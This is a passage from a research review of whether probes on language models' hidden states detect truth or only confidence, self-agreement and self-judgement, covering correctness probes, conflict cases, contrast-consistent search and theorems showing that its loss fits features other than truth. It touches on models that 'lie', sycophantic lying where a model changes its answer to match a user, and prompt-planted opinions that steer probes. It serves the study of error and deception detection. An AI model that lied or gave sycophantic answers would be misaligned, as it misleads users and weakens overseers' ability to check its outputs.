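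A probe with an AUROC of 0.77 is useful but far from reliable. A reviewer who checked the 5% of Qwen3-8B's unanimous FinQA answers that the probe rated most suspicious would find that 79% were wrong, compared with 23% of all its unanimous answers. But this would catch only 17% of the errors. Checking the most suspicious 30% would catch 60%.

On FinQA, the probe did better on confident answers than on unsure ones for two of the three models. It scored 0.77 on confident answers and 0.72 on unsure ones for Qwen3-8B, and 0.76 and 0.72 for Gemma-2-9B, but 0.70 and 0.73 for Llama-3.1-8B. On the whole, this supports the simpler explanation of Tan and colleagues' results, that their probe lost information about confidence rather than truth.

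The probe probably measures more than confidence. The combined classifier, which used correctness labels to learn how to weigh the token probabilities and the self-judgement, scored at most 0.65. Over all FinQA answers, the probe's score still correlated with correctness at 0.23 to 0.38 after Wang removed the linear effect of every confidence measure. The probe's advantage was also largest for specific kinds of mistake. On sign errors, where the number is right but a minus sign is missing or wrongly added, the probe scored 0.74 to 0.81 and the combined classifier 0.47 to 0.61. On computation errors, where the model found the right figures but calculated wrongly, the probe scored 0.70 to 0.74 and the combined classifier 0.50 to 0.56. The probe detected refusals to answer easily, but they made up at most 11% of the unanimous errors, and removing them changed its lead by only about 0.01.

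The column for the probe that saw only the question gives a stronger reason for caution. On FinQA, that probe scored between 0.70 and 0.73, so seeing the answer added about 0.04 for two models and nothing measurable for Llama-3.1-8B. The probe can't judge an answer that hasn't been generated yet, but it may have learned which questions the model tends to get wrong, such as those that require an unusual calculation. That information helps predict correctness, and the output signals mostly lack it, but it falls well short of recognizing a false statement.

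Two controls weaken the result further. Wang trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights. That probe scored 0.625, because even a random network's hidden states reflect the input words. The trained model's probe scored 0.786 over all FinQA answers, so surface features of the text could account for a little under half of its margin above 0.5. The comparison is rough because the control used a pilot set of 800 questions and did not group them by document. Probes on the trained models' input layer, which represents each token without its context, scored a similar 0.62 to 0.67.

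The other control, training on one dataset and testing on the other, lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, usually to below that of the output signals. Both datasets consist of questions about financial tables, so a general truth feature should have transferred between them. Tan and colleagues' probes lost less between SciQ and TriviaQA, about 0.06 on average for consistent errors, but that transfer was probably easier because both datasets test recall of short facts.

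### Final-layer entropy

A model's output can still help detect errors when agreement between its answers no longer does. Among answers above the 0.95 probability threshold used by Huang and colleagues, agreement between ten new samples detected errors barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. The entropy of the final layer did better, at 0.686 and 0.732.

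This entropy comes from the last step of the model's computation, which turns the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The formula is the same −Σ *p* ln *p* as for semantic entropy, but the sum runs over possible next tokens and needs no sampled answers. Final-layer entropy therefore measures confidence more finely than counting matching answers does, since it can distinguish a token with a probability of 0.96 from one with 0.999. Similarly, when Pawar and colleagues examined questions where every sampled answer had the same meaning, a measure of uncertainty based on token probabilities had a higher median for hallucinated answers than for the rest on six of their seven datasets.

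So a label-free method can score about 0.7 among very confident answers without any special information about truth. Such a score may not help much in practice. When Huang and colleagues set an entropy threshold to keep 97% of Llama-3-8B's confident correct answers, it removed only 4.8% of the confident errors.

Probes trained on correctness did somewhat better in the same paper. Linear probes on the middle layers had AUROCs of roughly 0.77 to 0.81 on 2,000 correct and 2,000 wrong answers, all above the 0.95 threshold. Part of this performance could come from recognizing which dataset a question came from. For Mistral-7B, 72% of the confident errors but only 50% of the confident correct answers came from PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and works. If the probe's examples had the same mix, recognizing PopQA questions alone would give an AUROC of 0.61.

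A successful probe doesn't show that the model has stored the right answer. For confident errors on PopQA, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 42 in Mistral-7B's vocabulary and 16 in Qwen3-8B's. On TriviaQA, the median ranks were 6 and 5. When a question is about an obscure subject, the hidden states may contain signs that something is unfamiliar but little information about the correct answer.

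### Gradient sensitivity

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, propose a detector that needs no labels at all. Their idea is that a well-supported fact depends on many redundant features, so small disturbances hardly affect it, whereas a memorized error is brittle. They take the model's answer and find the name in it, such as "Christopher Nolan". Then they compute the gradient, which is the direction and size of the change to the final layer's weights that would make this name more probable. They do this once for the normal question and once after adding random noise to its numerical representation. The score is

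S = ‖g‖ · (1 − cos(g, g′)),

where g is the gradient for the normal question, g′ is the gradient with noise, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. A large gradient that swings to a new direction under noise suggests an error.

Liew and colleagues tested the score on confident answers by sampling five responses per question at temperature 1 and keeping the questions with highly consistent responses. With Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on three datasets, the score's AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.78, the highest of seven methods each time. It beat the second-best method by about 0.12 on SQuAD and by at most 0.03 on TriviaQA and NQ. None of the other six methods was a probe trained on correctness.

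The test was less strict than it sounds, because the model's agreement with itself must still have varied somewhat across these questions. A version of semantic entropy that relies only on counting answers had scores between 0.58 and 0.76 on them. If the answers it counted had been unanimous, it would have scored exactly 0.5.

The score also contains a measure of confidence. For a token with probability *p*, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's raw output score is *p* − 1, which approaches zero as *p* approaches 1. The first factor, ‖g‖, therefore tends to be small for confident answers whether or not they are true. This factor is hard to reconcile with the theory behind the method, which assumes that the gradient without noise is zero, since S would then be zero too. The method can also flag rare but true facts, as Liew and colleagues acknowledge, because a model may have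 memorized them in the same brittle way. It seems better at detecting brittle memorization than falsehood, but it is still useful when agreement doesn't help.

### How much hidden states add to the output

Several papers from late 2026 are more skeptical about hidden states. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) argue that most studies compare probes with weak alternatives. They trained a strong alternative on correctness labels, using the text of the question and answer, the answer's length and format, token probabilities, agreement between samples and the model's stated confidence. Then they measured how much adding a probe's output raised the AUROC.

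The gain was 0.004 or less on questions that asked Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to recall the identifier of a known attack technique or software weakness. This is mostly because of the task. An answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist, and a classifier that saw only the identifiers already reached 0.983 for Qwen, which left hardly any room to improve. The gains were larger on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, at 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, though Llama's fell to 0.039 when the baseline also included the full text of the response.

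*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) similarly found that hidden states predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt did, a difference within the noise. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), a baseline that used only the prompt largely matched the probes' early signal for factual recall.

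Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed a direction by averaging the difference between the hidden states of correct and wrong answers to fifty questions with known answers. Choosing the option that lay furthest in this direction beat choosing the most probable one by up to 32 percentage points on two multiple-choice benchmarks, and by 38 to 52 on TruthfulQA. The paper's October 2026 version, retitled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, reaches the opposite conclusion, except on TruthfulQA.

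That exception matters here because TruthfulQA targets misconceptions that models repeat confidently. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy on this benchmark was low for both correct and wrong answers, with means of 0.060 and 0.115 and an AUROC of 0.58. Probes trained on correctness scored between 0.77 and 0.92. High scores on the benchmark's answers may not carry over to a model's own answers, though, since Lee and colleagues' detector did badly when they moved it from one to the other.

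These skeptical results are compatible with Wang's because they cover answers at every level of agreement. When agreement varies, the output already contains a strong clue, so a probe has less to add. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked each question in 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and sampling settings, and separated errors that some variation corrected from errors that none did. Internal signals became more informative than output signals for the errors that no variation corrected. Not all of these are consistent errors, since a model can be wrong every time without giving the same wrong answer.

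The skeptics are nonetheless right that the combined baseline in Wang's study lacked text features, and the scores of the random network and the input layer suggest that such features would help. A classifier trained on the words of the question and answer might close part of the gap between 0.65 and 0.77. Until someone tests this, the safest estimate is that hidden states contain a modest signal about unanimous errors beyond the model's expressed confidence, and that an unknown share of that signal is also present in the text.

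### The missing direct test

All of these probes were trained on correct labels, so their results show that a signal exists but not whether a probe trained on agreement labels would find it. Since all unanimous answers get the same agreement label, such a probe could find the signal only if unanimous errors resemble the answers on which the model varies.

No study found so far trains a probe on agreement labels and then tests it on consistent errors. Phillips and colleagues come closest, because they trained one probe to predict entropy and another to predict correctness on the same models. Qwen3-4B had a semantic entropy of zero on many TriviaQA questions. The correctness probe gave these questions a range of risk scores, often with higher scores for wrong answers. The main text reports no corresponding result for the entropy probe. Kossen and colleagues also trained both kinds of probe,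 but their comparison pools confident and unsure answers.

The experiment would take little extra work, because Wang has published the code and the scores for each example, and the data include both correctness and self-agreement for more than 3,000 FinQA answers per model. It would train the same classifier twice, once on correctness labels and once on self-agreement labels, and compare the two on unanimous answers. An AUROC near 0.5 for the agreement-trained probe would mean that it had learned nothing useful beyond agreement. A score of 0.6 would be ambiguous, because token probabilities and self-judgement also reach that level. The probe would have to score above about 0.65 on FinQA to show that it had learned more than a finer measure of confidence, and 0.70 to 0.77 to match the correctness-trained probe.

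A related result gives little reason to expect a high score. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) trained models to predict their own accuracy. In one test with Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the resulting confidence correlated more closely with the consistency of the model's answers (0.88) than with their accuracy (0.76), even though accuracy was the training target. Training on consistency instead seems unlikely to produce a measure of accuracy.

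## Experiments where correctness and the model's own judgement disagree

A language model asked to check its own answers usually endorses right ones more often than wrong ones. A probe trained on correctness can therefore score well by detecting whether the model would endorse an answer. If a model endorses 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, a probe that detects only endorsement has an AUROC of 0.85 over all answers. On conflict cases, where the model rejects a right answer or endorses a wrong one, the same probe has an AUROC of 0, while a perfect detector of correctness has an AUROC of 1.

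### Early work on probes and outputs

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, asked why probes were often slightly more accurate than the models' own outputs. Some researchers had taken this as a sign that models "lie". Liu and colleagues compared the probabilities that GPT2-XL and GPT-J gave to two possible answers with those from a linear correctness-trained probe, and sorted the disagreements into three kinds:

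- In confabulation, the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- In "deception", the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. The term comes from earlier work and implies no claim about intent.
- In heterogeneity, the probe and the output do well on different questions.

Most disagreements occurred where the probe or the output had low confidence. Confident disagreements of the "deception" kind were common only on CREAK, a set of true and false factual claims, where the probe also made many errors. GPT-J's output was right on 50.4% of CREAK claims, no better than guessing, so a poor prompt may explain much of the gap between the probe and the output there.

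The probes' advantage came largely from better calibration. On science questions, GPT-J's output was right 84.1% of the time and the probe 88.6%, but a weighted average of their probabilities reached 90.5%. The output therefore contained some information that the probe lacked.

### Lu's four groups of answers

Lu looked for conflict cases in mathematics problems and in questions about which actor played a character in a film. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Each question contributed one right and one wrong answer, and the model had to judge both firmly. The probes used the hidden state at the last token of the answer, before the model saw the request to judge it.

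Crossing correctness with self-judgement gives four groups. The counts are for mathematics.

| Group | Answer | Self-judgement | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Endorsed | 2,139 | 1,056 |
| B | Right | Rejected | 168 | 1,314 |
| C | Wrong | Endorsed | 1,719 | 249 |
| D | Wrong | Rejected | 588 | 2,121 |

The models often misjudged whether their answers to these questions were correct. Qwen2.5-7B judged 75% of its wrong answers to be right, and Qwen2.5-14B judged 55% of its right answers to be wrong. Across the four models and two subjects, 25% to 45% of answers were conflict cases (groups B and C).

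Let a, b, c and d be the average hidden states of the four groups. Lu builds three directions from them:

- The mixed direction is M = a − d, which compares right, endorsed answers with wrong, rejected ones.
- The self-judgement direction is J = ½[(a − b) + (c − d)], which compares endorsed with rejected answers while holding correctness fixed.
- The correctness direction is K = ½[(a − c) + (b − d)], which compares right with wrong answers while holding the self-judgement fixed.

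An answer's score is the dot product of its hidden state with the direction. Adding the last two formulas gives J + K = M, so a probe built from clear cases of right and wrong mixes the two signals.

Lu also tested a simpler direction, calculated without self-judgement by subtracting the average hidden state of all wrong answers from that of all right ones. Lu derived each direction from one subject and tested it on conflict cases from the other. The results are averaged over layers from 40% to 80% of the model's depth.

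| AUROC | Correctness-only direction, ranking C above B | J, for self-judgement | K, for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics to films | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films to mathematics | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics to films | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, films to mathematics | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics to films | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
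| Qwen2.5-14B, films to mathematics | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B, mathematics to films | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo-3-7B, films to mathematics | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

In all eight transfers, the correctness-only direction tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. Its AUROCs for detecting correctness on these cases were therefore 0.126 to 0.433, even though its labels recorded only correctness. The self-judgement direction transferred above chance every time, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction scored from 0.167 to 0.441, and seven of its eight confidence intervals were entirely below 0.5.

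### Why the correctness direction falls below chance

A direction with no useful information would score about 0.5. The correctness direction can score well below that only if it contains something that ranks conflict cases backward, as self-judgement does.

The formulas for J and K give K − J = b − c. Within one subject, the average score of group B on direction K therefore exceeds that of group C by

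K · (b − c) = K · K − K · J.

If K and J were perpendicular, K · J would be zero and K would rank rejected right answers above accepted wrong ones on average. The order reverses when K · J is larger than K · K. For the mixed direction M, the same calculation gives K · K − J · J, so M ranks the two groups in the same order as the longer of K and J.

One likely reason for the overlap is that K compares answers with the same yes-or-no self-judgement, and that label hides differences in degree. Suppose the model's average probability of "Yes" is 0.95 in group A, 0.15 in B, 0.85 in C and 0.05 in D, and the hidden state contains two numbers: ten times this probability, and a weaker correctness signal that is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The four averages are then (9.5, 1), (1.5, 1), (8.5, 0) and (0.5, 0), which makes K equal to (1, 1). Rejected right answers (B) score 1.5 + 1 = 2.5,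 and endorsed wrong answers (C) score 8.5. The small difference in endorsement within each label is enough to reverse the ranking because B and C differ so much in endorsement.

Lu's data are consistent with this. A regression on all four groups compared answers to the same question and estimated how strongly each transferred score depended on correctness and on self-judgement. For the correctness direction, the coefficients were 0.10 to 0.23 for correctness and 0.35 to 0.69 for self-judgement. When Llama-3.1-8B's correctness direction was transferred from mathematics to films, they were 0.21 and 0.55. The two effects oppose each other when correctness and self-judgement disagree, so a wrong answer that the model endorsed scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than a right answer that it rejected.

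All eight correctness coefficients were positive, with confidence intervals above zero. A direction with an AUROC below 0.5 on conflict cases therefore still carries some information about correctness, but self-judgement outweighs it. However, in six of the eight transfers, the self-judgement direction (J) responded more strongly to correctness than the correctness direction (K) did.

Changing the subject isn't the main cause of the failure. When Lu tested the directions on new questions from the same subject, K scored between 0.219 and 0.483 in seven of eight cases and 0.693 in the other, Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics. The self-judgement direction scored between 0.649 and 0.915.

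### Controls and limits

Lu repeated the transfers with controls for several possible explanations. The gap between the AUROCs of J and K stayed positive in all eight transfers after Lu adjusted for answer length and average token probability. It also stayed positive when the directions came only from differences between two answers to the same question, which removes anything the question contributes. Random directions and directions built from shuffled labels did not produce gaps this large.

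Directions from mathematics or films showed the same pattern on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and on a version of TruthfulQA with two options per question. Across 16 combinations of model, source and benchmark, J scored between 0.544 and 0.823 for self-judgement, while K scored between 0.206 and 0.487 for correctness. The researcher inserted each option's letter as the model's answer, so the test covers how the model judges answers it was given. Controlling for the letters and their probabilities removed the gap between J and K in one combination, OLMo-3-7B's transfer from films to TruthfulQA.

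A model might tend to say "Yes" regardless of the question, so Lu also asked it to answer X for correct and Y for incorrect, then swapped the letters and averaged the results. J still beat K in all 16 combinations, though four had very wide confidence intervals because the model rejected only 4 or 13 of the right answers.

These directions are differences between group averages, so they include every feature that differs between the groups. A fitted classifier such as logistic regression can learn to give less weight to a misleading feature. Lu didn't test one, so the results don't rule out better correctness-trained probes. Wang's logistic regressions separated right from wrong among unanimous answers.

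The conflict cases also differ from consistent errors, which matter most for agreement labels. The models' answers varied on every question in the main test, so the wrong answers they endorsed were not ones they gave every time. Lu's experiment shows that a model's judgement of its own answers can easily be mistaken for correctness, but it doesn't test whether the same is true of self-agreement.

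### Answers that survive a second question

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) studied repetition more directly, though over two turns of a conversation. After a model answered each of 200 trivia questions, the user asked it to answer again and to change its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong. Tran trained a probe on the correctness of the first answers, froze it, and applied it to the hidden states of the second answers.

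Qwen2.5-7B gave 81 answers that were wrong in both turns. On questions that the probe had not trained on, the probe's score for these answers rose by an average of 0.32 from the first turn to the second, as if they had become more likely to be right. For Llama-3-8B, the score rose by 0.20. The effect was not reliable in the other four models, and in three of them the scores fell. Some of the rise could come from the probe working less well on second-turn hidden states, since wrong answers start with low scores and have more room to rise.

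The probability that Qwen2.5-7B assigned to its own answer being true rose by only 0.012 on the same wrong answers. At least in this model, then, a probe's score can change with the persistence of an answer while the model's own judgement barely changes. A probe trained on correctness may therefore be detecting repetition, which is separate from the model's judgement.

### Features for uncertainty and error

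*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test of agreement. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each hidden state as a combination of learned components called features, only a few of which are active at once. It measures uncertainty on MMLU as the entropy of the model's probabilities for the four answer letters. For one-letter answers, semantic entropy at temperature 1 would approach this value as the number of samples grew.

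Patel and colleagues labelled the questions in the lowest quarter by entropy "confident" and those in the highest quarter "uncertain", and left out the rest. For each feature, they compared uncertain right answers with confident right answers to isolate uncertainty, and confident wrong answers with confident right answers to isolate error.

| Feature type | More active than on confident right answers in | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
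|---|---|---|---|
| Pure uncertainty | Uncertain right answers only | 700 | 7,766 |
| Pure incorrectness | Confident wrong answers only | 255 | 3,778 |
| Mixed | Both | 102 | 934 |

A truth probe would most need the pure incorrectness features, because they distinguish wrong from right among confident answers. But these features were also the weakest. Classifiers that used them predicted correctness at close to chance, and switching them off individually hardly changed the models' accuracy. Three mixed features from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787, almost as good as entropy's 0.805.

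The evidence for a separate kind of error feature is fragile. When Patel and colleagues split all the questions at the median entropy, instead of using only the highest and lowest quarters, just 7.5% of Llama's pure incorrectness features kept their classification, and most of the others became mixed. By comparison, 90.2% of the mixed features kept theirs. The researchers also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some could be false positives.

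Another experiment made Llama much more confident with little change in accuracy. Switching off 55 selected mixed features lowered average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205, but raised accuracy only from 61.9% to 63.0%. The selection included only features that could be switched off individually without lowering accuracy. Switching off features selected only for lowering entropy reduced entropy by a similar amount, but also reduced accuracy by 10.8 points. In both cases, sampled answers would agree far more often, so labels based on agreement would mark more answers as "true".

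### How widely truth directions are shared

If hidden states had one direction for truth, a probe trained on one subject should find it and work on others. Results from probes trained on simple statements offer some support for a single direction. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones about the same facts. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar because 0.5 is chance level, but their probes also transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or" and to question answering.

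Testing a probe at only one layer can be misleading. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." The probes from layer 4 onward were almost perfect on statements like these, but those between layers 4 and 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements. A probe that detected whether a city and country belong together would give the same results, because adding "not" reverses the truth of a statement without changing its city or country. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

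Harder tasks also limited transfer. A probe trained on counting statements about two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on statements about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. The hidden states therefore contained information that the first probe missed.

When Poulis and colleagues put the instruction "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the ones found without it. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to simple facts without an instruction, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with one. Asking for a judgement seems to make the model represent different kinds of truth more similarly. This would make sense if the shared part were the model's judgement, as in Lu's experiments. Simple facts can't test this explanation, though, because a model usually judges them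 correctly.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hidden states contain both general and specific truth directions. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to match a user's stated belief. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, including sycophantic lying, so poor transfer from one dataset doesn't show that no general direction exists.

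The sycophancy labels depend on whether the model departs from its first answer, which may have been wrong, so a probe could do well on them by detecting that departure without detecting correctness. The separation between sycophancy and other falsehoods also grew with post-training. Probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

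Two directions can look unrelated and still rank answers similarly. The ordinary cosine between them gives every dimension of the hidden state equal weight, including thousands that hardly vary. Ying and colleagues instead used

(w₁ᵀΣw₂) / √[(w₁ᵀΣw₁)(w₂ᵀΣw₂)],

where w₁ and w₂ are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the hidden states in the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores, before the final σ, on that data. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Nearly perpendicular probes, such as those of Lee and colleagues, are therefore weaker evidence against a shared signal than they appear, although a failed transfer remains a failed transfer.

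*The Confidence Manifold* reports a similar benefit from training on several datasets. Probes trained on correctness using only TruthfulQA had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other benchmarks. When the probes were trained on several datasets and tested on a held-out one, the averages rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. The three small GPT-2 models gained little.

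The wider training sets make it harder for a probe to rely on a feature of one topic. A probe can still rely on the model's self-judgement, which is available on every topic and transferred better than correctness in Lu's experiments. The lead of semantic entropy probes on unseen tasks is similarly ambiguous, because a model's confidence is also available on every topic.

### What agreement labels could select

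Agreement labels are informative about correctness only to the extent that repeated answers are more often right. A calculation from Wang's figures for Qwen3-8B on FinQA shows that 77% of answers labelled "true" are right, compared with 35% of those labelled "false". This gives an idea of how much a simple probe could learn about correctness from the labels.

Suppose the hidden state has a repetition feature, which is 1 for repeated answers and 0 for others, and a separate truth feature, which is L for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. A probe built like Lu's correctness-only direction, but from agreement labels, gives the repetition feature a weight of 1 and the truth feature a weight of (0.77 − 0.35)L = 0.42L. A repeated wrong answer then scores 1, and a right answer that the model doesn't repeat scores 0.42L². The right answer ranks higher only if L is more than about 1.5, which means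 the truth feature must be over 1.5 times as strong as the repetition feature.

With correctness labels, the truth feature gets its full weight of L. The repetition feature gets a weight of 0.28, because the model repeats 91% of its right answers and 63% of its wrong ones. The right answer now ranks higher if L is more than about 0.53. Correctness labels thus make the probe favor truth much more, though Lu's results show that a probe trained on them can still follow a competing feature if that feature is strong enough.

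Under these assumptions, the agreement-trained probe would still rank right above wrong among repeated answers, since the repetition feature is the same for both and the probe gives some weight to the truth feature. It would do this because it is crude. Logistic regression with plenty of data would, as explained earlier, rely almost entirely on repetition. The mixed features found by Patel and colleagues are a more robust way to separate right from wrong answers, since they respond to uncertainty and also differ between right and wrong confident answers. A probe could learn them from agreement labels and detect some confident errors as a side effect. The pure incorrectness features wouldn't help, because they don't distinguish confident from uncertain right answers.

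*The Confidence Manifold* states that probes trained on stand-ins for entropy fail to separate right from wrong answers, but its main results include no score for them. Neither Lu nor Patel and colleagues trained such a probe. If the model more often repeats answers it endorses than answers it rejects, a probe trained on agreement would probably favor endorsed wrong answers over rejected right ones at least as strongly as Lu's correctness-only direction did.

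A direct test would cross correctness with both self-judgement and self-agreement, giving eight groups instead of four. The most informative comparison would be between right and wrong answers that the model repeats and firmly endorses. If an agreement-trained probe separated them, it would be detecting something beyond self-agreement and self-judgement. Matching the answers on token probability and exact strength of endorsement would help to show whether the probe was detecting truth or a finer measure of confidence.

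## Proofs and experiments on logical consistency as the training signal

A model can agree with itself by being logically consistent, as well as by repeating an answer. If it gives a statement a probability of 0.9, it should give the negation a probability of 0.1. A probe can learn from this requirement without sampled answers or labels for which statements are true. Burns and colleagues trained such probes in 2022, two years before PINOSE and the semantic entropy probes. A 2023 proof shows that many properties other than truth meet the requirement equally well.

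### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues call their method contrast-consistent search (CCS). It works on questions with two possible answers:

1. The researcher turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two is true.
2. The model processes both texts, and the researcher stores the hidden state at the last token of each.
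3. The hidden states differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" hidden state from every "Yes" hidden state, and does the same for "No". This step is called normalization.
4. A probe of the usual form, σ(w·h + b), gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

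L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for every text, so the second term penalizes the probe unless at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two outputs of 0.5 give 0.25.

The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". A probe that outputs 1 for every true text and 0 for every false one has zero loss, and so does a probe that does the reverse. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the test labels and kept the more accurate one, though they also describe how one could, in principle, choose without labels. Keeping the better reading also raises the score of an uninformative probe, since one that is right 40% of the time counts as 60% accurate.

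Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that each of the two options came up equally often. Logistic regression trained on correct labels reached 83.7%, so the hidden states contained much information that CCS missed.

Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. One model, UnifiedQA, fell in accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its hidden states rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The prefix may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy because it was unusual, not because it was misleading, since the researchers noticed that correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way. This weakens the result as evidence that a probe can recover knowledge that a model's output misstates.

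### Two theorems about the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved two theorems about this loss. (Farquhar later led the work on semantic entropy described earlier. In this section, "Farquhar and colleagues" means the 2023 paper.)

The first theorem is that any yes-or-no property of the questions attains the minimum loss. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The property could be whether the question has an even number of words. Now take a probe with p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q). Substituting these into the loss gives

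[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + [min(h, 1 − h)]² = (h − h)² + 0² = 0.

The second term is zero because either h or 1 − h is always zero. CCS predicts "Yes" when the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above one half, and here that average is h(q). A probe that outputs "Yes" for every question with an even number of words therefore has the same loss as a perfect truth probe. A probe that reproduces the model's misconceptions also has zero loss, as long as it rates each myth true and its negation false.

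The second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. For any trained probe and any other property g(q), there is a new probe that predicts g and has the same loss. On every question where the original probe's prediction differs from g, the new probe replaces both outputs with one minus their value. The first term of the loss stays the same because (1 − p⁺) − p⁻ is the negative of p⁺ − (1 − p⁻), and squaring removes the sign.

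The second term, as Burns and colleagues wrote it, rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, so changing p⁺ and p⁻ from 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.8 would lower the loss. To correct this, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the term with the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. They also used this version in their experiments.

Both theorems establish which probes could exist, but not which one training finds. A linear probe can't compute every property from a hidden state. Among the properties it can compute, the one it learns depends on the model, the prompt and the optimization, any of which might happen to favor truth.

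The contrast pairs do prevent a probe from reaching zero loss by reading many properties directly. For example, the number of words in the question is the same in both halves of a pair, so a probe that read only this number would give both halves the same output. The original loss would then be at least 0.2, its value when both outputs are 0.4. A probe can use the word count to reach zero loss only if the hidden state contains a feature that combines the count with the answer, such as one that is high for an even count with "Yes" or an odd count with "No", and low for the other two combinations. Truth is also a feature of this kind, because whether a text is true depends on both the question and the answer. Another is whether the answer matches an opinion stated earlier in the prompt.

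### Experiments with rival features

To find out what training favors in practice, Farquhar and colleagues inserted rival features into the prompts. They tested Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B with extra training to follow instructions. The main datasets were IMDb (whether a film review is positive or negative), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), and DBpedia (which of two topics a text has). They ran each method with 50 random seeds, which for CCS changed only the probe's starting weights.

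They also tested two methods that don't use logical consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most, and k-means sorts data into a chosen number of clusters, in this case two. They applied both methods to the difference between the two hidden states in each pair.

In the first experiment, a random half of the prompts ended with the word "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". In the second, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion on the review from Alice, a character described as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The third experiment only implied an opinion. Its prompt contained worked examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, gave the wrong topic whenever a text was about a company. Half of the test texts were about companies.

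| | Chinchilla-70B | T5-11B | T5-FLAN-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random words** | On IMDb, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. PCA, k-means and many CCS runs separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. | Similar on IMDb and BoolQ, with lower accuracies. | More resistant, but some CCS runs followed the word. |
| **Stated opinion** | The methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion after one mention. | The same. | The methods followed Alice only after several mentions, and CCS runs were divided. |
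| **Implied opinion** | On company texts, almost half of the CCS runs predicted Alice's wrong answer. PCA and k-means stayed accurate. | CCS was about 60% accurate on other topics, with or without Alice's bias. | Accuracy was high, with or without Alice's bias. |

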